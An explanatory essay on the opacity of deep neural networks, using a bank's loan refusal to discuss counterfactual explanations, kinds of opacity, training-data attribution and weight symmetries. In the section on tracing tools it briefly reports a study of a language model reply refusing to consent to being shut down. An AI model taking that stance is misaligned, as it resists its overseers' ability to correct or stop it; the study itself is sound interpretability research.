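# Why deep neural networks are hard to interpret, and how their opacity compares with that of people and organisations

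## What an explanation of a decision can mean

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The calculations depend on numbers called weights, of which large networks have billions. Engineers choose the layout, and an automatic process called training sets the weights from examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can rerun it on the same input and print every number it computes. Yet even computer scientists struggle to say why a given input led to a given output, as Beisbart notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Philosophers and engineers call such a system opaque, or a black box. Opacity here means that someone with a reason to know how a decision came about does not know. People and organisations can be opaque in this sense too.

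Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the applicant wants to know why. The refusal might have come from a neural network that takes in the details of the application and outputs a number for the risk, with the bank turning down everyone above a set limit. It might have come from a loan officer who read the file and had a bad feeling about it, or from a credit committee that discussed the case in private and voted.

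### Four questions in one "why"

That request can mean at least four things:

- How did the decider come to be as it is?
- What happened inside it this time?
- Which change in the application would have altered the result?
- Was the refusal justified?

The loan officer's history is her career, including the bad loans she remembers. A committee's history includes its members, its rules and the past losses that shaped them, and a network's includes its design and training data. All of this can be on record without showing how one particular application was decided. To understand that, the applicant needs a mechanistic explanation, an account of which internal parts did what to turn this input into this output. It would cover who raised which figure and whose vote that changed in the committee, or the weights and the values computed from them in the network.

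An applicant who mostly wants the loan may care more about what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that lenders tell applicants this, for example that they earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. The general form of such an explanation is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*, and would have returned *p′* if they had had the values *v′*. The best explanation gives the smallest change that would bring the wanted result. The paper gave explanations three purposes (understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a better one next time) and argued that none of them requires explaining the system's internal logic. The bank can find the £45,000 figure by running altered applications through its model, without disclosing the model.

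Which change counts as smallest, for example £15,000 more income or five more years at the same address, depends on how one measures distance between applications. Wachter and colleagues do not prescribe a measure. They suggest giving several counterfactuals, partly because a single one may point to something the applicant cannot change.

A counterfactual can also be correct but misleading. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example using a model trained on German credit data, in which an applicant without savings learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks may bring approval. That advice could be correct even if the model would refuse the same applicant with savings of 150 marks. The paper proposes stating a region of stability, a range around the suggested change within which the result holds, and proves that counterfactuals without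 one give no reliable information about how the decision function behaves. A sensible bank would not write so erratic a rule by hand, but it is less safe to assume that a trained model has no such reversals.

For years, US credit law has required lenders to give a related kind of answer, an "adverse action notice" that lists the principal reasons for a refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats both kinds of explanation as picking out the features of an application that mattered, but with different definitions of "mattered". A notice that cites low income need not state how much income would have been enough.

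Whether the refusal was justified is a further question. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) argues that when a bank rejects a credit card application and people ask why, they want reasons as well as causes. A justification is a reason that would make the decision right, whether or not it caused the decision. A faithful explanation states what actually caused it. If the officer refused because of the applicant's accent but cites the applicant's debts, which may be excellent grounds for refusal, her answer could justify the decision without faithfully explaining it. A faithful explanation can also show that a refusal was unjustified.

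According to Selbst and Barocas's *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), people usually judge a decision rule by whether it seems intuitively reasonable. This works for "refused because of unpaid debts" but fails for a strange statistical pattern that is neither obviously sensible nor obviously wrong. Selbst and Barocas therefore separate two properties that critics of algorithms tend to conflate. An inscrutable model is one that people cannot understand even when they can inspect it. A nonintuitive model may be fully understandable, but it relies on relationships that people cannot assess by intuition.
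Inscrutability can be addressed by describing the rules, but nonintuitiveness requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas look for that explanation in the records of how people developed the model.

### From a written rule to a network

A written rule is the easiest decision procedure to explain. Wachter and colleagues quote one from MYCIN, an early medical program: if an organism is gram-negative and has the shape of a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. A bank could similarly have a written rule to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income. The rule shows what happened and what would have changed the result, and its author can defend it. People made the hard judgements beforehand, when they settled what counts as a debt and why half a year is the limit.

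A linear score replaces the rule with a sum. It turns each fact about the applicant into a number *x*, multiplies that number by a weight *w*, and adds up the results with a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

When a score is a sum, each term shows what one fact contributed. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people, now uses a similar method. It gives points for each of twelve criteria and adds them up, on a scale from 100 to 999. The age of a person's oldest bank contract earns nothing if the contract is less than three months old, and up to 69 points, the maximum, once it reaches twenty years. Inquiries from outside the banking sector over the past twelve months earn up to 99 points, with the full 99 for at most one inquiry and none for four or more. Someone whose oldest bank contract is brand-new and who has four such inquiries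 therefore scores 168 points less than someone with the best values on both criteria, if their points on the other ten are the same.

A network consists of many small units called neurons, and each of them starts with just such a sum. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function *f* to it:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation for this input. A common choice for *f* leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on income and −2 on debts, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and *b* = −0.5. For an applicant with £30,000 of income and £10,000 of debts, the sum is 3 − 2 − 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. A pay rise of £10,000 lifts it to 1.5. For an applicant with the same income but £20,000 of debts, the sum is −1.5 before the rise and −0.5 after it, so the activation is zero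 both times. This applicant would have to earn more than £45,000 for the activation to rise above zero. The effect of an extra £10,000 of income therefore depends on the rest of the applicant's file, whereas in a linear score it is the same for every applicant.

Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs of the next layer. A network is deep if it has more than one layer between input and output. The extra layers are useful because *f* is nonlinear. Without *f*, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear score, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With *f*, neurons in later layers can respond to combinations of combinations of inputs. A person can trace two or three neurons on paper, but nobody can keep track of a million.

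The weights come from training. In the bank's case the examples are past customers whose repayment record is known. At first the weights are random and so are the network's risk estimates. The training procedure compares each estimate with what the customer did and expresses the mistakes as one number, the error *L*. It then works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

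new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. If the network gave a low risk to a customer who later defaulted, the correction adjusts the weights slightly so that a similar customer would get a somewhat higher risk. The procedure repeats this over all the examples, often many times. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically do not choose the values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. It is also unclear why training arrives at these values rather than others.

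Training does not test whether a pattern is a good reason for a decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first circulated in 2016, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange things are basketballs. A network trained on these pictures may classify every orange object as a basketball and still score well on new pictures from the same source.

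Language models, the networks behind chatbots, use the same parts to predict text. The program cuts a text into short pieces, mostly words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. The layers transform these lists, mixing in information from earlier pieces, and the last layer gives a probability for every piece that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a model writes a refusal letter one piece at a time. Training first adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting the next piece across an enormous amount of writing, then adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions.

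### Opaque for what reason, and to whom

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* contains the standard list of reasons why an algorithm can be opaque. A company or state may keep it secret. The person affected may lack the technical skill to read it. Or it may compute over very many variables at once, in a way so unlike human reasoning that even a skilled reader with full access cannot follow it. Doboszewski and Elder still use the list in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), and the lawyer Chesterman similarly distinguishes proprietary, complex and "natural" opacity in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*.

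The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A court can order a bank to hand over a secret model, and an expert can explain a complicated program to a judge. According to Chesterman, neither situation is new to the law. He sees three options for systems that are opaque by nature: developing new forms of explanation, accepting that some decisions have no explanation, or keeping machines from making certain decisions. Two of Burrell's reasons apply almost unchanged to the committee, since a bank can withhold the committee's minutes and an outsider may not understand the credit jargon in them.

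Whether secrecy or lack of skill makes a system opaque depends on who is asking. Under the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, which Zednik uses, a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be whatever the person could cite to explain the output, and uses the example of a loan-risk system to show how much they vary among the people involved with one bank.

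| Person | What this person has to know |
|---|---|
| Teller who enters the data | That the date of birth goes in as year, month, day |
| Employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Applicant | Which facts, such as a low income, contributed to the refusal |
| Examiner from a regulator | Whether the system links a foreign place of birth with high risk |
| Software engineer | Which internal variables lie between input and output, so as to change them |

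Only the engineer has to look inside the system. The teller has to know what goes into it and what comes out. Zednik argues that the employee who decides, the applicant and the examiner mainly need to look outwards, at the facts about people that the inputs and outputs stand for. This fits the employee's needs better than those of an applicant who suspects that the stated factors were not the real ones. She may never want to see the network's weights, but somebody has to check the bank's account against the system on her behalf. A tool made for one of these people also does not automatically serve another. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) grant in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that simplified models of a complex system are useful for teaching trained professionals to predict its decisions and to see how it might break, but a refused applicant has no such training and needs to understand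 only one decision.

Müller classifies opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when the bank could find out the reasons but does not pass them on, "standard" when the bank's own analysts do not know them either, and "deep" when even the best analysts could not find out. The boundary between standard and deep opacity is hard to draw with confidence. Humphreys also had a category for what a person cannot possibly know, but as Zednik observes, he meant impossible in practice. That depends on time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can shrink the category.

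### Are linear models any clearer?

Lipton disputes that linear models, like the score used for comparison so far, are generally more transparent than neural networks. He argues that "transparent" can mean three things. A person may be able to work through the whole model in reasonable time, which he calls simulatability. Each input, weight and step may have an intuitive meaning of its own, which he calls decomposability. Or the training method may be well understood, for instance because it provably always arrives at the same solution.

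Linear models are clearly better on the last count, but on the others it depends on the model. A person may be able to work through a small network but not a linear score with thousands of terms. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that engineers have combined and transformed until they no longer mean anything to a reader, whereas the network can start from nearly raw data. Readers can also misinterpret a weight that has a plain label. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it leaves them out, vaccination may partly stand in for frailty and seem to raise the risk, so a reader would be wrong to take the weight as the effect of the vaccine.

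Lipton adds that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency. People explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

A credit score can be simple enough to recalculate and still be opaque to some of the people it rates. Before March 2026, Germany's SCHUFA score used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. It now uses twelve, few enough to add up by hand, and SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent score of its kind in the world. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) reviewed complaints that reached its advice centres between March and May 2026. Its report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), describes one customer who could not tell which factors had lowered his rating or how to improve it, and others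 who asked about their own case and received general remarks about the method. These are striking cases picked from advice work, and the federation warns that they don't show how common such problems are.

Other complaints would remain even if SCHUFA showed customers the calculation line by line. A man with more than €300,000 at hand and no debts resented his score of 695. Another customer, marked down over housing, asked what his flat had to do with his finances. vzbv reports that people found it illogical to lose points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. To answer the objection about moving, SCHUFA would need evidence that people who have recently moved repay less reliably, and then an argument that a lender may hold this against someone who has always repaid reliably.

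## Tracing how a network was made, and what the trace leaves out

Suppose the bank that refused the loan rents its network from a software firm, which trained it on the repayment records of several lenders. An investigator acting for the applicant can begin with the production trace, a record of the materials, steps, people and suppliers behind a product. She can use it to answer many of her questions.

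### From old loan files to a refusal

The chain begins with the data. If the firm recorded where each file on a past borrower came from, the investigator can check whether the firm was entitled to use the files and what sort of people they describe. Only people who got a loan have a repayment record, so the files leave out anyone whom every lender turned away. Müller mentions proposals for a standard "datasheet" to accompany every dataset, which would make such biases easier to spot.

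Next, an engineer filters the files. He might drop every file with less than three years of address history. Few recent immigrants would remain, so the network's estimates for them would rest on a handful of cases. The investigator could discover this from a few lines of the filtering program, but hardly from the finished weights, which contain no record of the missing files.

The engineer also chooses the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers and the list of inputs. If place of birth is not an input, the network cannot use it directly, though other inputs may serve as proxies for it.

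A full record of the training run includes the random starting weights, the order of the examples, the step size and the software version. A second engineer can use this record to repeat the run and should get the same weights, apart from rounding differences between machines. Matching weights would confirm that the network came from the data and program the firm named, and that nobody altered it afterwards.

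Many networks then go through further tuning, often on far less data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its language model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 4.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in that data. The final stage, which teaches the model to follow instructions, used only 1.6 billion of them, about one in 2,900. A trace that covered 99.9 per cent of the data could therefore miss that entire stage.

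The last step is deployment. Here a different company, the bank, connects the network to its application form and sets the risk limit. If the form sends monthly income where the network expects yearly income, every applicant's income appears to be one-twelfth of its true value. Records of this step help to establish that the software firm is responsible for the risk estimate and the bank for the limit and the form. Without them, each can blame the other, and the applicant may hear only that "the system has decided", as in Müller's example. Some firms refuse to publish records of any step, but suppose this investigator gets them all.

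### The comparison with a pencil

She repeats the training and gets the same network, which refuses the application again. She now knows how the network was made, but not how it arrived at a high risk rating for this application.

One might reply that this is normal for manufactured goods. The classic statement is Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958), in which a pencil describes its own manufacture. Its wood is cedar from California and Oregon, its "lead" is graphite from Ceylon mixed with clay from Mississippi, its lacquer contains castor oil, and its eraser contains a product of rapeseed oil. The pencil claims that nobody on earth knows how to make one, although American factories were making about one and a half billion a year. Millions of people, including the president of the pencil company, each add a tiny piece of know-how, and no "master mind" directs them. Read was arguing for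 free markets, but the essay also suggests a defence of neural networks, which is that people rely all the time on things that no single person understands.

The comparison fails because the knowledge needed to explain a pencil exists, though it is scattered among many people. If a pencil writes too faintly, the person who mixes the graphite and clay can explain that more clay makes a harder, paler lead. A meeting of the right specialists could account for the whole pencil. A meeting of everyone who worked on the bank's network, from the people who collected the files to those who installed the program, could not fully explain how it works. Each understands their own step, but training set the weights, so nobody there can explain how the network rates this applicant a high risk.

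Still, the comparison fits questions about supply and responsibility well, since the answers to those are scattered among many people. It may also credit the pencil makers with too much understanding, because craftsmen have often used recipes that worked long before anyone could explain why. The tree in Read's essay is a closer parallel than the pencil. He writes that people can describe a tree only superficially, and that no human mind could even record the constant changes in its molecules, let alone direct them. A forester can grow thousands of cedars without being able to design one, and engineers who train networks are in much the same position, except that they can record every change.

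### Opaque in use, opaque in origin

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot generally say why it produces output *y* from input *x*. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. He compares this distinction to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. She could point to a patch on the X-ray, or she could say that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

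To find the source of each kind of opacity, Søgaard starts with models people can follow, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), and adds one property of neural networks at a time. Size alone is enough to cause inference opacity, since nobody can take in a tree with a million nested conditions. Size alone doesn't cause training opacity, because in some simple statistical models every number is a frequency in the data, and anyone can recompute any of them, however many there are. Training opacity comes from learning in small batches whose order affects the result. By this standard, even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order of the batches.

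He also shows that the two are independent. By a very unlikely coincidence, a network's random starting weights could exactly match the weights another network reached after training on a million loan files. Both networks would treat every applicant identically and be equally hard to understand, though one had never been trained. So a network's history cannot be the explanation of how it works, but it may still be good evidence, because it suggests which patterns to look for.

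### Which past customers made the difference?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to find the examples that contributed to a particular output. The obvious method is to remove one past customer, retrain the network and see how the applicant's risk changes. With a million past customers that means a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a shortcut from statistics that estimates the change without retraining. Let *w* stand for all the weights together, *z* for a past customer, *L* for the error and *f* for the output of interest, here the applicant's risk:

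influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*w*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *w*)

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇*L*(*z*, *w*) lists, for every weight, how fast the error on customer *z* changes with that weight. It gives the direction in which *z* pulls the weights.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error over all customers curves as the weights move, and the formula uses its inverse. Koh and Liang describe this term as the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving a weight would greatly increase the error on other customers, *z* can hardly shift it.
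- ∇*f*(*w*) lists how fast the applicant's risk changes with each weight. The small ᵀ means that one multiplies this list by the result so far, weight by weight, and adds up the products.
- The minus sign is there because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the error.

The result is the effect of counting *z* slightly more heavily. Multiplying it by −1/*n* estimates the effect of removing *z* from *n* customers.

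Suppose a network has a single weight and was trained on 1,000 past customers, one of whom defaulted. Raising the weight lowers the error on the defaulter at a rate of 0.4 and raises the applicant's predicted risk at a rate of 0.5. The curvature, which reflects how sharply the error on the other customers rises as the weight moves away from its trained value, is 0.2. The defaulter's influence is −0.5 × (1/0.2) × (−0.4) = 1, so training without the defaulter would lower the applicant's predicted risk by about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the curvature were 0.02, the difference would be about one percentage point.

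The derivation assumes that the error forms a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple model that meets both assumptions and recognises handwritten digits, and the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Their error surfaces have flat stretches and downward curves, and engineers rarely train them to a minimum. A network with a million weights also has a trillion pairs of weights, which makes *H* too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

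The usual repairs to the formula change what it estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain that it now estimates the effect an example would have if the weights had to stay close to their present values. They therefore expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of connected units that together carry out a step of the computation.

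### The same files, a different network

A finding about which examples influenced one network may not hold for another trained on the same data. Søgaard points out that different examples will influence two networks if they start from different random weights, even when they are trained on the same data in the same order. The same happens if they start out identical but are trained on the data in a different order. An example changes the weights only to the extent that the network currently gets it wrong, which depends on what the network has already learned. For instance, the record of an indebted defaulter changes a network little if the network already links heavy debts with default, but may change it a lot if the network has so far relied on addresses.

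This is a practical problem for attribution. *f-INE* (2025) traces the unreliability of influence scores to methods that ignore randomness in training, such as the shuffling of the data. Researchers can deal with this problem in two ways, each suited to a different question.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a range of possible networks and ask how a training example changes that range. In a small artificial task, they found that removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions of retrained networks vary much more. A past customer's record could likewise make the risk figure for some applicants depend less on randomness in training.

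However, one particular network refused the applicant. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025, *MAGIC*) removed the randomness from training by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, then calculated each example's influence through the entire training run. To test their predictions, they removed random sets of 1 per cent of the examples and retrained. For a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For an instruction-tuned language model with about two billion weights, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

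That is strong evidence that the effect of data on a single network can be calculated, provided somebody kept the record of the run. The calculation also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smoothly varying effects, and engineers have to adapt many standard procedures to meet this condition. Even then, the investigator could find out that the applicant's risk would have been three points lower without a certain set of files, but not what the network had learned from them.

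*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with a further difficulty, which arises when a system's behaviour affects the data it later learns from, as a lender's network can. If the bank refuses a group of people, it never finds out whether they would have repaid, so one early file may determine which later files exist. A calculation on only the files the bank has cannot capture this effect.

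### What tracing tools find

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, they traced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the ship's computer, Hal, behind. Influence was generally spread over many passages, which counts against the idea that such models mostly copy a few sources. But the team could search only a fraction of the training data. They also analysed models that had not yet been tuned, although a tuned model had written the reply, so their trace leaves out the effect of tuning.

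Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a stricter test than checking whether the passages look right. They trained small language models twice, once on everything and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or bore on a certain fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained on everything got right, so that the removed sentences were the likely source of the ability. Then they counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores contained the pattern or stated the fact.

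The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences were of the right kind. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, it was at most 35 per cent. Many of the misses were still related to the sentence or fact being tested. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model with "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

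So an investigator with such a list would have real clues mixed with sentences that merely share a name, and no easy way to tell them apart. The models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

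Liu and colleagues' OLMoTrace takes a simpler approach, searching the full 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for stretches of a model's answer that appear there word for word. Because the text is sorted in advance, a search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open web pages from the training data that contained the same words and judge how reliable those pages were.

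A match shows that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat it as a cause of the answer or support for it. The search also misses text copied with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a program breaks up the matches, so the true source no longer ranks first for longer passages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by an OLMo model. Of the copied tokens, 86 per cent were in the reasoning before the answer, 12 per cent in the explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision itself. If a language model wrote the bank's refusals, the search might find the source of their stock phrases but nothing about the decision to refuse.

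The Allen Institute also publishes checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, which let researchers see when an ability appeared. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces parts inside a model to the training data that formed them, then changes that data to check whether the parts form differently. This method connects how a network was trained to how it works, but only for parts that someone has already identified.

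### Why a complete record may not be enough

Søgaard thinks a full training history would make the origin of the weights accessible, but very hard to summarise. By his estimate, a history of *m* batches and *n* weights contains at least *m* × *n*² interactions, which is 10¹⁸ for a million batches and a million weights.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that length is not the main problem. They use "learning opacity" to mean not understanding how the weights develop during training, for example why one run settles quickly and another never does. Researchers have complete access to this process, since they have the update rule, the data and the program, but they often cannot predict even the general character of a run without carrying it out.

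A short formula shows how this can happen. It replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), then does the same to the result, and so on. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. A reader can see the whole rule but could not have guessed either result.

Stein and Raidl find three related features in the training of networks. The first is sensitivity to the initial weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task when engineers drew these weights at random from one range, but failed when they used another. The second is feedback. Each weight's next change depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. The third is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

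Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since a network without these features would no longer learn in the same way. The evidence for the first feature is weaker than the comparison with chaotic formulas suggests. It concerns different methods of choosing the starting weights, and they grant that it is disputable whether those are small changes. A network that is unpredictable in detail may also still be understandable at a coarser level. Ecologists can explain why predator and prey numbers rise and fall together, even though they cannot follow every hunt, and Stein and Raidl suggest looking for a similar level of description for networks.

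## Reading the weights directly

Even if nobody can say why training arrived at these weights, the investigator can still read them. She can also rerun the refusal and print every activation. If the network were small enough, that would give her a full explanation.

### A network small enough to read

Suppose one part of the bank's system compares the income an applicant declares, *x*₁, with the income the bank has verified, *x*₂, both in tens of thousands of pounds. It has two neurons and one output:

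*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero. The network has six weights, each 1 or −1, and the constants *b* are zero.

| Declared *x*₁ | Verified *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

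The output is the size of the gap between declared and verified income, in units of £10,000. An applicant who declares £50,000 when the bank can verify only £30,000 gets a 2, and so does one who declares £30,000 when the bank can verify £50,000. If both declare £10,000 more, the first applicant's output rises to 3 and the second's falls to 1. Unlike a term in a linear score, declared income (*x*₁) therefore has no fixed effect, and an average would be misleading. If half the applicants overstate their income by at least £10,000 and the other half understate it by at least £10,000, declaring another £10,000 changes every applicant's output but has an average effect of zero.

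Under Stein and Raidl's formal test, a linear function's output for the sum of two inputs must equal the sum of its outputs for each. The network is not linear, because its outputs for (5, 3) and (3, 5) add up to 4, but its output for their sum, (8, 8), is 0.

A reader can still understand this network, because she can replace all six weights with the phrase "size of the gap". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Knowing the phrase meets this definition, because it lets the reader predict that any two equal incomes will give zero.

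### The same behaviour from different numbers

Each weight in a larger network may not have a meaning that a reader could find, because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. The incoming weights of the income-gap network, listed neuron by neuron, are 1, −1, −1, 1. If the two neurons swap places, the list becomes −1, 1, 1, −1. Every number now has the opposite sign, yet every applicant gets the same output, because *h*₁ + *h*₂ equals *h*₂ + *h*₁.

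The sizes of the weights can change as well. Suppose an engineer doubles the incoming weights of *h*₁ and halves its outgoing weight. For the applicant with (5, 3), *h*₁ is now ReLU(10 − 6) = 4, and half of 4 is 2, as before. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for a neuron with incoming weights *w*, constant *b* and outgoing weights *a*:

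(*w*, *b*, *a*) → (*αw*, *αb*, *a*/*α*)

This works for any positive number *α*, because ReLU(*αz*) = *α* ReLU(*z*). A neuron with a large incoming weight or a large activation may therefore still have little effect, because its outgoing weights may be small.

Reordering is possible whatever nonlinear function the neurons share. Rescaling needs a function like ReLU, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that language models allow even more freedom in attention, the component that brings in information from earlier text. Attention multiplies two tables of weights. An engineer can transform one table in any reversible way and make up for it in the other, so a single number in either table means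 little by itself.

A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 possible orderings, which is 2 for two neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. The total for several layers is the product of the counts for each layer (*Model Merging*, 2026). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for three layers of 512 neurons and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier. For comparison, it cites an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

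This matters when comparing two networks. Suppose the bank trains the income-gap network twice, and the second network has its neurons swapped. Averaging the two, weight by weight, turns every incoming weight into zero. The averaged network outputs zero for everyone, although the originals behaved identically. Ainsworth and colleagues avoid this by first reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, which their fastest method does in seconds. They could then blend two separately trained image classifiers in any proportion with no rise in error. Reordering does not always work, and they constructed a case in which no reordering helps.

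Reordering and rescaling are thus more of a nuisance than a barrier, since engineers can agree on a standard order and scale. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) adds that for some networks of every layout these are the only changes that preserve behaviour, though other networks allow more. It is a bigger problem that two networks can give the same answers by different steps. This one has three neurons:

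*y* = 2 ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁) + ReLU(*x*₂)

It also outputs the gap between any two non-negative incomes, but no swapping or scaling turns it into the two-neuron version. An investigator could tell which version the bank was using from the weights but not from the answers alone, which is a good reason to examine the weights.

### From six weights to 2.8 trillion

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and constants), according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes. A person reading one parameter a second without a break would need about 89,000 years to read them all. The model uses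 only about 104 billion parameters at a time, but reading those would still take about 3,300 years.

Following the calculation would take far longer than reading the weights. Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication for every piece of text. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about a million years to redo those behind a refusal letter of 300 pieces. The computer scientist Alan Fern says in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, but he calls such a trace "completely uninterpretable to a human".

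The bank's risk network might have only a million weights, which someone could read in under twelve days. That person probably wouldn't understand the refusal any better, because the number of weights is only one of three obstacles. The other two are that the weights interact and that they have no labels.

Computers help most with the quantity of numbers. If all 2.8 trillion were terms in a linear score, a program could sort them by their effect on this applicant and print the twenty largest, and the investigator would know exactly what each contributed.

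Interaction makes such a list unreliable. For the applicant with (5, 3), deleting *h*₂ from the income-gap network changes nothing, while deleting *h*₁ reduces the output to zero. The reverse is true for the applicant with (3, 5). Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given applicant, and the network behaves like a linear score as long as no neuron switches. For everyone who declares more than the bank can verify, the income-gap network is *x*₁ − *x*₂. An exact formula of this kind exists for the refused applicant too, but a small change to her application may switch a neuron and change the formula. A network with *n* neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, although many of the patterns may never occur.

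The missing labels would be a problem even in a small network. The income-gap network is about income only because of the names on the application form. The same six weights could be used to compare two thermometers. A programmer who wrote this calculation by hand would probably call the result "income gap", but training leaves the values computed between the inputs and the output unnamed.

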